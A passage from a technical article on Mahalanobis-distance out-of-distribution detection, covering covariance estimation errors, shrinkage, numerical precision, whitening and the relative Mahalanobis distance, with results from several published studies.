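$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i^{\top}S^{-1}z_i=\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(S^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_iz_i^{\top}\Big)=\operatorname{tr}(I)=d,$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The result is 512 in the example, however good or bad the estimate is. A new ID input $z$ played no part in computing $S$. For Gaussian data the average of $S^{-1}$ is $\frac{n}{n-d-1}\Sigma^{-1}$, so the expected distance of a new input is

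$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^{\top}S^{-1}z\big]=\frac{n}{n-d-1}\,d=\frac{1000}{487}\times512\approx1{,}051.$$

Estimating the mean as well raises this slightly, to about 1,055. The gap exists because each fitting sample widens $S$ along its own deviation, which reduces its distance.

A threshold based on the fitting data can therefore be far too low for new inputs. For 512 Gaussian features with a known covariance, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 566. Under the estimated covariance, new ID inputs have a mean score of about 1,050 and a standard deviation of about 94, so a detector using that threshold flags nearly all of them.

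Most of this problem does not show up in AUROC, because AUROC compares new ID inputs with OOD inputs and the distances of both are inflated. AUROC still falls somewhat, because the uneven weights add noise. For example, an OOD input's distance under the true covariance might be 96 above the ID average, or three standard deviations. Under the estimated covariance, its expected distance is about 197 above the average, but this is only 2.1 standard deviations.

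The error can be serious even when samples seem plentiful. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest taking the DDU threshold from the training set, at the 99% level. If a CIFAR-10 class had 5,000 training images and 640 exactly Gaussian features, about 99% of those images would have distances below 720. New images of the same class would average about 734, so the detector would reject more than half of them instead of 1%.

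Held-out ID inputs give an honest threshold. If the developer can't spare any, a formula gives the distance that a fitting sample would have had if the covariance had been computed without it. With a known mean and a distance of $D$ on the fitting data, this is

$$D_{\text{left out}}=\frac{(n-1)\,D}{n-D}.$$

In the example, the formula changes a distance of 512 to 1,048, close to the value for new data. It corrects only the covariance. The network was also trained on these images, so their features may lie closer to their class means than those of new images do, and held-out inputs remain the better choice.

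The gap also appears in practice. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) used networks trained only on ImageNet to look for manufacturing defects. For each of 15 kinds of object or surface, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of flawless examples, then set the threshold from the theoretical distribution of Gaussian distances, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The actual rate with the smaller of two networks was 99.8%.

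Rippel and colleagues then enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, generated over 100 passes through the data. This reduced the rate to 13.5% for the smaller network, but the rate for the larger one was still 44.7%. Altered copies can raise the rank of the estimate, but they add only the kinds of variation that the alterations produce.

### Adding a small constant

The simplest fix is to add a constant $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal, replacing $S$ with $S+\varepsilon I$. This raises every eigenvalue by $\varepsilon$, so empty directions get variance $\varepsilon$ and the matrix becomes invertible. The fix assumes that $\varepsilon$ is a reasonable estimate of the variance in those directions. It is usually a very poor estimate if $\varepsilon$ is just the smallest value that makes the computation run.

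If a CIFAR-100 class has 141 empty directions, each with a true variance of 0.01, then with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ those directions add about $141\times0.01/10^{-6}=1.4$ million to the squared distance for a new image of that class. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, they would add about 141, as they should. At the smaller value, the distance measures almost only how far an input lies outside the directions that the class's training images span.

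Fortuna, an open-source library for uncertainty estimation, contains a routine adapted from DDU's released code. It computes a separate covariance for each class, then tries constants in increasing order, starting with zero and about $10^{-308}$, followed by the powers of ten from $10^{-10}$ to 0.1. It keeps the first constant for which the log densities at the class means are all valid numbers. This tests only whether the arithmetic works, because the routine does not check how new ID inputs score.

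In the 2023 conference version of the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of a dataset of handwritten digits. The smallest training set had only about 120 images per class. They plotted the log densities of test images on a scale marked in units of $10^{14}$, whereas a typical log density under a 512-dimensional Gaussian with unit variances is about −730. Values of order $10^{14}$ require estimated variances very close to zero.

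Near-singular covariance matrices can still give a useful ranking. The same version compares separate covariances with a shared one on the same features for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the separate covariances had the higher AUROC in every case except when the OOD images were house numbers. A score that mostly measures how far an input lies outside each class's training directions can still separate OOD inputs from new ID inputs if the OOD inputs lie farther outside. But the score's absolute values mean little, and a threshold set on the training data is useless.

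### Numerical precision

Rounding error can also make small eigenvalues wrong, regardless of sample size. Single precision, the usual number format in deep learning, keeps about seven significant digits. If the largest eigenvalue of a covariance is 10, computed eigenvalues below roughly $10^{-6}$ are mostly rounding error. They can even be negative, in which case deviations in those directions reduce the distance and make an unusual input look more familiar.

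A small constant added to the diagonal can be lost to the same rounding error. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from the open-source library of OOD detectors pytorch-ood, computes the shared matrix by summing the products of deviations without dividing by $N$, then adds $10^{-6}$ to the diagonal and inverts the result. Leaving out the division makes every distance $N$ times smaller, which doesn't affect the ranking. But a feature with variance 0.1 over 50,000 images has a diagonal entry of 5,000, and single-precision numbers near 5,000 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding $10^{-6}$ doesn't change the entry.

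The constant does take effect for a feature that is zero on every training image. Its diagonal entry becomes $10^{-6}$, so a value of 0.1 there adds 10,000 to a new input's distance. On this scale, an ordinary ID input with 512 features has a total distance of about 0.01, a million times smaller.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by converting the features to double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, and subtracting the mean before they multiply. Taking the eigenvalues from a singular value decomposition of the centred features also helps, because forming the covariance first squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Conversion can't restore digits already lost in the network. Many networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. Rounding alone gives a feature in that range a variance of about 0.0003, so an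 eigenvalue below 0.0003 that comes from such features is probably an artefact.

### Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage

Shrinkage towards the average variance is a more principled repair. It replaces $S$ by

$$S_\rho=(1-\rho)\,S+\rho\,m\,I,\qquad m=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the eigenvalues and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards $m$. An empty direction gets variance $\rho m$, so the constant adapts to the scale of the features.

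Ledoit and Wolf's method, published in 2004, chooses $\rho$ from the data. Its criterion is the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}\|S_\rho-\Sigma\|^2$, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Write $\mu$ for the mean of the true eigenvalues. If $S$ is right on average and $m$ is close to $\mu$, the error splits into two parts:

$$(1-\rho)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2+\rho^2\,\|\Sigma-\mu I\|^2.$$

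The first part is sampling error, which shrinkage reduces. The second is the error from pulling the estimate towards a matrix with equal variances. The sum is smallest at

$$\rho^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2+\|\Sigma-\mu I\|^2}.$$

Both quantities involve the unknown $\Sigma$, so Ledoit and Wolf estimate them from the same samples:

$$\hat\rho=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\tfrac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\big\|(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}-S\big\|^2}{\|S-mI\|^2}\right).$$

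The method therefore needs no OOD examples or tuning. Chi and Lange explain that it is asymptotically the best estimator with this linear form under squared error.

When every true variance is 1, the second part of the error is zero and $\rho^*$ is 1, so shrinkage removes the whole spread of sample eigenvalues from 0.08 to 2.94. Trained features usually have unequal variances. Suppose 12 of 512 directions have variance 10 and the other 500 have variance 0.01, so the mean is 0.244. With 1,000 Gaussian samples, the sampling error is about 17 and the second part is about 1,170, which gives $\rho^*=0.014$. An eigenvalue of 0.01 then rises only to 0.013. A fixed $\rho$ of 0.1 would raise it to 0.033 and cut its weight in the distance from 100 to 30.

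### When shrinkage removes noise and when it removes signal

The effect is stronger when the variances are fewer and the mean is higher. Take two directions with estimated variances 10 and 0.01, whose mean is 5.005, and let $\rho=0.1$. The variances become

$$0.9\times10+0.5005=9.50,\qquad 0.9\times0.01+0.5005=0.51.$$

Shrinkage barely changes the weight on the strong direction, from 0.100 to 0.105, but reduces the weight on the weak direction from 100 to about 2. A deviation of 0.3 in the weak direction, which is three of the original standard deviations, adds 9 to the distance before shrinkage and 0.18 afterwards. The 95% threshold for two Gaussian features is 5.99. After shrinkage, a deviation in the weak direction alone must reach 1.75 to exceed that threshold, which is more than 17 of the original standard deviations.

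Whether this helps depends on whether the estimate of 0.01 was accurate. If the true variance is 0.5 and the samples happened to vary much less, the old weight of 100 was far too high, and shrinkage corrects it almost exactly. If the true variance is 0.01, a deviation of 0.3 is rare among ID inputs, and shrinkage discards evidence that may distinguish an OOD input.

The Ledoit-Wolf criterion applies the same $\rho$ to every eigenvalue, so it can't treat these cases differently in each direction. It also measures errors in the covariance, while the detector uses the inverse. Raising an eigenvalue by 0.5 counts as the same error under the criterion whether the true value is 10 or 0.01. When the detector computes the distance, the first change has a negligible effect, while the second reduces that direction's weight by a factor of about 50.

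Held-out ID inputs can separate the two cases. A developer computes the eigenvectors from one part of the data and measures the variance along each of them on another part. In the example with 512 unit variances, the held-out variance along the eigenvector whose estimated variance was 0.08 would be about 1, which would show that the small estimate was noise. A held-out variance close to the original estimate means that the direction really is narrow. A large weight on that direction is then statistically justified, although OOD inputs may not deviate there.

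Nonlinear shrinkage builds a similar correction into the estimator by adjusting each eigenvalue separately. Chi and Lange warn that linear shrinkage improves little on $S$ when samples are plentiful relative to the dimension or when the true eigenvalues are widely dispersed. Those of trained features often are. Compared with linear shrinkage that reaches the same ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue, Chi and Lange's method lowers large eigenvalues more and raises small ones less, so it preserves more of the weight on narrow directions. They choose the shrinkage strength that maximizes the Gaussian likelihood of held-out data. This criterion heavily penalizes variances that are much too small, but a higher ID likelihood does not always improve OOD detection.

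Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions*, adjust the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance to maximize the probability of detecting a shifted mean at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their test uses a Mahalanobis distance to compare a single new observation with a reference sample, and they list OOD detection for neural classifiers among its applications. On simulated data and real measurements, it detected up to 50% more shifts than the best competing methods at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The method requires an assumption about the directions in which shifts are likely. Its theory covers only cases with more samples than features, and it assumes that the new observation comes from a distribution with the same covariance as the reference data, an assumption that OOD features may violate.

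### Ignoring directions or correlations

The pseudo-inverse replaces each non-zero eigenvalue by its reciprocal and leaves the zeros as zeros, so deviations in directions where the training data don't vary add nothing to the distance. If all the training points lie on the horizontal axis with mean zero, the point $(0,100)$ has a distance of zero and counts as familiar. Adding a tiny constant to the covariance diagonal instead gives the same point an enormous distance.

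The pseudo-inverse also makes the training distances useless for telling typical samples from strange ones. When $n\le d$ and the samples are in general position, every sample is at distance exactly $n-1$ from the sample mean, so all 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class would get 499. Small positive eigenvalues also remain a problem, because the pseudo-inverse turns them into large weights.

For classification, ignoring the empty directions may be harmless. *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis* drops them from its decision rule on the grounds that they add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect which class is chosen. This argument doesn't apply to OOD detection, because a detector should flag an input that is far from every class by the same amount.

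A diagonal covariance keeps each feature's variance and sets all correlations to zero. It needs only $d$ numbers and is invertible unless some feature is constant. Rippel and colleagues found constant features among their ResNet features, because the activation function set some to zero for all normal images. A diagonal covariance also misses inputs whose features are individually ordinary but combine in an unusual way. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, it gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ the same distance of 2.

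Principal component analysis drops the directions of smallest variance, whose eigenvalues are hardest to estimate. Ahuja and colleagues kept 99.5% of the variance, but *ReMaD* keeps 95% because a higher cut-off can retain many noisy directions when the variance is spread over a long tail. Dropping directions this way treats them as noise, but Kamoi and Kobayashi's results contradict that assumption for at least one network. In Rippel and colleagues' experiment with altered copies, keeping 99% of the variance cut the smaller network's false-alarm rate from 13.5% to 5.8%, but AUROC also fell from 93.2% to 90.3%.

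A low-rank-plus-diagonal model is a compromise. In its simplest form, the $k$ strongest directions keep their own variances and all the others share one variance $\sigma^2$. The distance becomes

$$D(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}+\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $r^2$ is the squared length of whatever part of the deviation lies outside those $k$ directions. The model still responds to deviations in weak and empty directions, but it doesn't trust any single small eigenvalue. With 2,048 features and $k=50$, it needs about 101,000 numbers for the covariance, compared with 2.1 million for a full matrix. A more flexible version, factor analysis, gives each feature its own leftover variance.

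Using a single variance $\sigma^2$ for all the weak directions assumes that they vary about equally. If their true variances range from 0.1 down to 0.001, a shared value near 0.05 gives deviations in the narrowest directions far too little weight. Estimating $\sigma^2$ from held-out inputs is safer than averaging the leftover eigenvalues, because the leading directions account for more of the variance in the fitting data than in new inputs.

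### What comparisons on deep features have found

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) compared covariance estimators in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained the language model RoBERTa on only five or ten example sentences per class to recognize what a chatbot user wants. The OOD sentences expressed wishes outside these classes.

They first varied only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. With a network trained on five sentences per class, a covariance from 60 sentences gave an AUROC of 85.0% on the dataset ROSTD, and one from about 30,000 sentences gave 98.9%. The features could already separate familiar from unfamiliar sentences, but the poor covariance estimate hid this. Most of the gain came with the first 400 sentences. A covariance from 400 samples is still singular in RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, so good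 detection did not require full rank.

The table shows the average AUROC in percent over 20 runs, ordered by the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. ROSTD-coarse is ROSTD with its classes merged into three.

| Dataset | Sentences | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, $\rho=0.1$ | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
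| ROSTD-coarse | 30 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| SNIPS | 50 | 85.3 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| ROSTD | 120 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

With very few samples, every repair beat the pseudo-inverse by a wide margin, but the advantage was gone at 1,500 samples. The choice among the repairs hardly mattered. Fixed and Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage stayed within 0.1 points of each other throughout, and the diagonal was at most 0.6 points behind the better of them, while results often varied by several points between runs. With 15 to 60 samples in 768 dimensions, the data contain little reliable information about correlations, so little is lost by using only the diagonal.

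Rippel and colleagues found correlations much more valuable. They compared a full covariance, estimated with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, with a diagonal covariance and with Euclidean distance. At the best of nine depths in their larger network, which had 272 features, the AUROC was 96.7% for the full covariance, 85.1% for the diagonal and 82.9% for Euclidean distance. One possible reason is that their network had never trained on the objects in question, so it had not been trained to gather the normal images into compact clusters. The study doesn't show how much shrinkage contributed, because it includes no results for a full covariance without shrinkage.

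Few studies directly compare covariance estimators on deep features, and most recent work uses one estimator without testing alternatives. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) uses Ledoit-Wolf for a text detector with 77 features and examines the limits of shrinkage when the useful signal lies in high-variance directions. *ReMaD* uses its 95% truncation. Robinson and Latimer compare several forms of shrinkage, but on simulated data and measurements such as radio signal strength. No comparable study covers the case that matters most for large image classifiers, which is a pooled covariance with many samples per feature and eigenvalues that differ by several orders of magnitude.

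Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage is a sensible default for a pooled covariance because it usually changes the estimate little when samples are plentiful. With fewer than about ten samples per feature, a developer should also try a diagonal model and a low-rank-plus-diagonal model, and compare all three on the same held-out inputs. If the ranking changes sharply when the constant added to the diagonal increases from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, the score depends on directions whose variance the data have not determined.

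## Whitening and the directions that carry the signal

Even when the covariance is estimated perfectly, using the Mahalanobis distance is a choice to give every direction the same average weight, however little variance it has. Studies disagree about whether this helps or hurts, and the effect depends on the network and the kind of OOD input.

### Whitening and linear invariance

Dividing each eigenvector coordinate by its standard deviation, as described earlier, is only one way to whiten. Any square matrix $W$ with $W^{\top}W=\Sigma^{-1}$ also works, because the covariance of the features becomes $W\Sigma W^{\top}=I$. The Mahalanobis distance is again an ordinary squared length:

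$$D(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}W^{\top}W(z-\mu)=\|W(z-\mu)\|^2.$$

Many matrices qualify, since rotating whitened features changes neither their covariance nor the distances between them.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) splits the distance into two factors: the squared length of the deviation before whitening, and the stretch, which is the average of $1/\lambda_j$ weighted by the share of the squared deviation along each eigenvector. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the points $A=(1,1)$ and $B=(1,-1)$ both have squared length 2, but their stretches are 0.56 and 5, which gives the distances of 1.11 and 10. On real features the two factors usually offset each other, because ID inputs with long deviations deviate mostly along directions of high variance and so tend to have low stretch.

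Suppose a developer replaces every feature vector $z$ by $Az+b$ before fitting, where $A$ is invertible. The mean becomes $A\mu+b$ and the covariance $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, so the new distance is

$$\begin{aligned}D'(Az+b)&=(z-\mu)^{\top}A^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}A(z-\mu)\\&=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=D(z).\end{aligned}$$

The log density changes only by $-\log|\det A|$, which is the same for every input and class. Standardizing the features, whitening them or multiplying them all by 100 therefore has no effect on an unregularized score, apart from rounding error. The proof doesn't cover PCA that drops components, because that map has no inverse.

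### When whitening first does change the score

Whitening or standardizing beforehand matters when some other step depends on the scale of the features or on the choice of axes.

- Shrinkage towards the identity depends on scale. In the earlier example with variances of 10 and 0.01, shrinkage with $\rho=0.1$ cut the weight on the weak direction from 100 to about 2. If the developer standardizes first, both variances equal 1 and shrinkage changes nothing. Whitening with the same covariance estimate always has this effect, because the estimate becomes the identity matrix, which is also the shrinkage target.
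- A diagonal covariance depends on the axes. On the raw features with correlation 0.8, it gives $A$ and $B$ equal distances. After whitening, it separates them just as the full covariance does.
- Cosine scores compare angles, and whitening changes angles. With the same two features, the perpendicular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ end up 143 degrees apart.
- Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to nearby training examples. On raw features, directions of high variance dominate this distance; after whitening, all directions count equally.
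- Dividing by length is not a linear step, so its order relative to whitening matters. If a developer centres the features on the overall mean and whitens them by their total covariance, the squared length of each result is its Mahalanobis distance from that mean. Unit-length normalization at this point removes that distance entirely.

### Within-class and total covariance

The shared covariance $\Sigma$ describes variation around the class means. The total covariance $\Sigma_0$ describes variation around the overall mean $\mu_0$, ignoring the labels, and so includes the differences between classes:

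$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\Sigma_B,\qquad \Sigma_B=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^{\top}.$$

Suppose two equally common classes have means $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, and within each class the two features are uncorrelated with variance 1. Whitening by the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ leaves the data unchanged. Across the whole dataset, the features have variances 10 and 1, so whitening by the total covariance $\Sigma_0$ divides the first feature by 3.16. The whole dataset then has unit variance in every direction, but each class has a variance of only 0.1 along the first feature.

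The table gives three scores for four inputs. The plain distance is the distance to the nearest class mean under $\Sigma$. The marginal distance, $D_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$, uses one Gaussian fitted to all the data. The relative distance is the plain distance minus the marginal one.

| Input | Plain | Marginal | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$, a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
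| $(0,0)$, midway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| $(6,0)$, beyond one class | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| $(3,3)$, off to the side of one class | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

The last three inputs are equally unusual under the plain distance. The empty midpoint is the most typical input possible under the marginal distance. The relative distance gives $(3,3)$ the same score as a class mean, because the classes do not differ in the second feature and any deviation in that feature cancels.

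Linderman and colleagues use both covariances to prepare features for their diagonal models. They whiten by the total covariance, dropping directions with eigenvalues below about $10^{-7}$, and then rotate the features so that the shared covariance is diagonal. The relative distance doesn't change, by the invariance above, but the diagonal models benefit because the rotation brings the individual class covariances closer to diagonal on average.

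### Directions of little use for classification

Lee and colleagues presented their score as a by-product of classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi argued instead that it works because it picks up information that the classifier hardly uses. They supported this with their earlier result that 503 low-variance directions detect house numbers as well as all 512 do. They also trained a simple linear classifier on the principal components of the same CIFAR-10 network's features. It reached 94.1% accuracy both with all 512 components and with the first nine alone. With the other 503 it reached only 20.5%, when guessing would give 10%.

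Kamoi and Kobayashi chose nine arbitrarily, but it is a natural choice here because the means of ten classes, measured from the overall mean, can span at most nine directions. In all other directions, the class means are the same.

If class information contributes little to detection, a score that ignores the labels should do about as well. Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed the marginal distance for this reason, and on this pair of datasets it had the same AUROC as the plain distance, 93.92%. A partial distance, which sums the terms $y_j^2/\lambda_j$ over only some of the eigenvectors, reached 93.94% when it left out the first nine components of the marginal fit. They then combined several layers and perturbed the inputs, as Lee and colleagues had done, on 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The marginal and class-based versions differed by at most 0.8 points.

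Those 18 results depend on tuning with images from the OOD dataset. When the tuning images came from another dataset, the two versions diverged, and each was ahead in some cases. With scene photographs as OOD inputs, the class-based score reached 98.4% on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 93.0% for the marginal score. On one CIFAR-100 network, the marginal score reached 76.7%, compared with 43.4% for the class-based score.

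Kamoi and Kobayashi also reasoned that a score based on unused information should combine well with one based on the classifier's confidence. They added ODIN to the marginal score. ODIN takes the highest class probability after softening the probabilities and slightly perturbing the input. On OOD datasets not used for tuning, the combination did better than the marginal score alone in six of eight tests with CIFAR-trained networks. It lowered AUROC by 15 and 20 points in the other two, so the combination needs checking on each network.

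### What the relative distance cancels

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, by Ren and colleagues, starts from the opposite complaint. On near OOD inputs, the many directions that do not separate the classes can drown out the few that do. The relative score subtracts the marginal distance to remove them:

$$r(x)=\min_c D_c(z)-D_0(z).$$

Up to a constant, $-r(x)/2$ is the log ratio of the input's likelihood under the best-fitting class to its likelihood under a background model of all the data.

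Linear invariance makes it possible to say exactly what cancels. Use Linderman and colleagues' coordinates, in which $\mu_0=0$, $\Sigma_0=I$ and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $s_1,\dots,s_d$. Write $m_{cj}$ for the mean of class $c$ along direction $j$. Then

$$D_c(z)-D_0(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[\frac{(z_j-m_{cj})^2}{s_j}-z_j^2\right].$$

If all classes have the same mean along direction $j$, then $m_{cj}=0$ for every class, all the variance is within classes, and $s_j=1$. The term becomes $z_j^2-z_j^2=0$, however extreme $z_j$ is. Since $C$ class means differ along at most $C-1$ directions, at most $C-1$ terms remain. The relative distance therefore depends on at most nine directions for a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, and at most 99 for a CIFAR-100 network with 640. With ImageNet's thousand classes and 768 features, no term has to cancel, but directions in which the class means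 hardly differ still get little weight.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simulation of 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only the first feature separates the classes. The two classes have means of −1 and 1 in that feature, and the OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3. An average OOD input is therefore eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds 64 to its plain distance. But the sum over all 1,024 features has a standard deviation of about 45 for ID inputs and 48 for OOD inputs. Treating both sums as Gaussian gives an expected AUROC of about 83%, and the simulation gave 83.13%. The relative distance removes almost all of the contribution from the other 1,023 features, and its AUROC was 100%.

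Similarly, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, OOD inputs had clearly larger average deviations than ID inputs only along the 120 or so eigenvectors of highest variance. Along the rest, the averages were about the same, but those directions supplied a large part of the total distance. Subtracting the marginal distance brought their contribution close to zero.

The next table shows AUROC in percent for some of the tests. CLINC is a set of requests to a chatbot, and its OOD inputs are requests outside the known categories. The genomics test uses short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria as ID inputs and from 60 other classes as OOD inputs. "Pre-trained only" means that the network was not trained on the ID classes, so it gives no class probabilities.

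| Network | ID and OOD data | Plain | Relative | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Convolutional network, trained from scratch | Genomics | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
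| BERT, pre-trained only | CLINC | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| BERT, pre-trained only | Genomics | 48.5 | 60.4 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 55.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

The gains over the plain distance are large for networks that have not yet learned the ID classes. Fine-tuning removes these gains in the CIFAR-100 and CLINC tests, and Ren and colleagues suggest it does so by suppressing features that do not distinguish the classes. The gains over the highest class probability are much smaller, and there is no gain in the last row.

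The genomics results also depend on when training stops. For the network trained from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 steps to 53.1% after 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. With BERT, the plain distance peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning, above the relative distance's final 72.0%, but a developer without OOD examples would not know to stop there.

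These findings seem to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi. On the CIFAR-100 network, the marginal distance scored 52.9%, barely better than guessing. A partial distance over the highest-variance directions peaked at 79.7% when it used 76 directions, and AUROC fell as Ren and colleagues removed the top directions. The choice of OOD data probably explains the discrepancy. House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in general appearance, which can show up in directions that all classes share, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 look alike and differ mainly in what they depict.

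### When the relative distance helps and when it hurts

Later comparisons show that whether OOD inputs are near or far only partly explains how much the relative distance helps. In Linderman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, switching from the plain to the relative distance raised AUROC from 69.3% to 83.0% even for far OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 85.4% to 89.8% for near inputs and from 90.2% to 92.4% for far ones, so using the nine directions that separate the classes worked better than using all 512. On ImageNet, the relative distance raised AUROC by one point for near inputs and did not improve it for far ones.

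Müller and Hein compared the two scores on 44 ImageNet models, using FPR95. One of their five OOD datasets is NINCO, a set of near OOD photographs with images of ImageNet classes removed. On NINCO, the relative distance reduced the average FPR95 from 53.8% to 49.2%. Averaged over all five datasets, FPR95 fell only from 42.5% to 41.8%, improving for 29 models and getting worse for 15.

Some of the losses were large. For a standard ResNet-50, FPR95 fell from 69.9% to 58.2% on NINCO but rose from about 44% to 64% on average over the other four datasets. This fits the algebra, since the subtraction removes both noise that obscures near-OOD inputs and deviations in shared directions that would have helped detect other OOD inputs.

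Unit-length normalization partly fixes the same problem. After Müller and Hein rescaled the features, the plain distance had an average FPR95 of 34.9% and the relative distance 38.9%. On NINCO the two were nearly tied, at 42.9% and 43.2%. So for an ImageNet-scale model, it makes sense to try the plain distance on rescaled features first.

Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance improved results for 15 of 22 pre-trained image models, with the largest gains among models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes. It lowered average FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8% for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, and from 56.5% to 36.7% for EVA02, a similar model. But lack of fine-tuning alone does not reliably predict improvement. For DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, average FPR95 rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.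 On NINCO, where the relative distance usually helps, it rose from 42.4% to 57.7%.

Adjusting the covariance, like subtracting the marginal distance, can reduce the weight of unhelpful directions. With a small ResNet on four near-OOD tests, the adjustment in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) raised the plain distance's average AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8%. It also improved the relative distance, so subtracting the marginal distance had not corrected all the badly chosen weights.

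### Keeping only the first or last eigenvectors

To find out which part of the spectrum matters most, Janiak and colleagues recomputed FPR95 with only the first $K$ eigenvectors, which have the highest variance, and then with only the last $K$. They varied $K$ and tested several models. Some models came close to their best result with a few leading directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. The vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k did best mainly with the low-variance directions.

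They also measured how much more, on average, OOD inputs deviate than ID inputs along each direction, after dividing by the variance. A large difference did not guarantee good detection. BEiTv2, another vision transformer, had larger differences across many directions when fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes than when fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, yet it detected OOD inputs no better. An average doesn't measure how widely individual scores vary, and in Ren and colleagues' simulation that variation was enough to hide a difference of 64.

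The relative distance also helps the ImageNet-21k transformer greatly, even though the low-variance directions in Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network carried little class information. A direction can have low variance within classes and still separate them well. Sorting directions by variance and by class separation gave nearly the same division in the CIFAR-10 network, but it need not do so in a model with hundreds of useful directions.

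### What this means for discarding components

Variance alone is a poor reason to drop a direction. A developer can usually remove a direction without further tests only if it is constant or its variance comes from rounding error. For the rest, the evidence supports measuring what each part of the spectrum contributes. A developer can do this by repeating Janiak and colleagues' comparison of the first $K$, the last $K$ and all directions, using test shifts that resemble the expected ones. The tests should include both unfamiliar classes and changes in appearance, since removing the same directions may improve detection of one and worsen detection of the other.

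When there are far fewer classes than features, switching to the relative distance itself discards components. The relative distance needs only one more mean and covariance matrix, so a developer can compute it alongside the plain distance and compare the two on the same inputs. If each detects OOD inputs that the other misses, the detector can flag an input when either score is high, with both thresholds raised so that the pair still accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs.

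Classification accuracy is a poor guide to how many components to keep. In Linderman and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, accuracy levelled off at about 256 of 768 components, while near-OOD detection with the diagonal models was still improving.

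## Choosing how much of the length to remove

Unit-length normalization removes every difference in length between feature vectors, and skipping it keeps them all. Janiak and colleagues treat these as two settings on a continuous scale. They divide each feature vector by a power of its own length,

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}},$$

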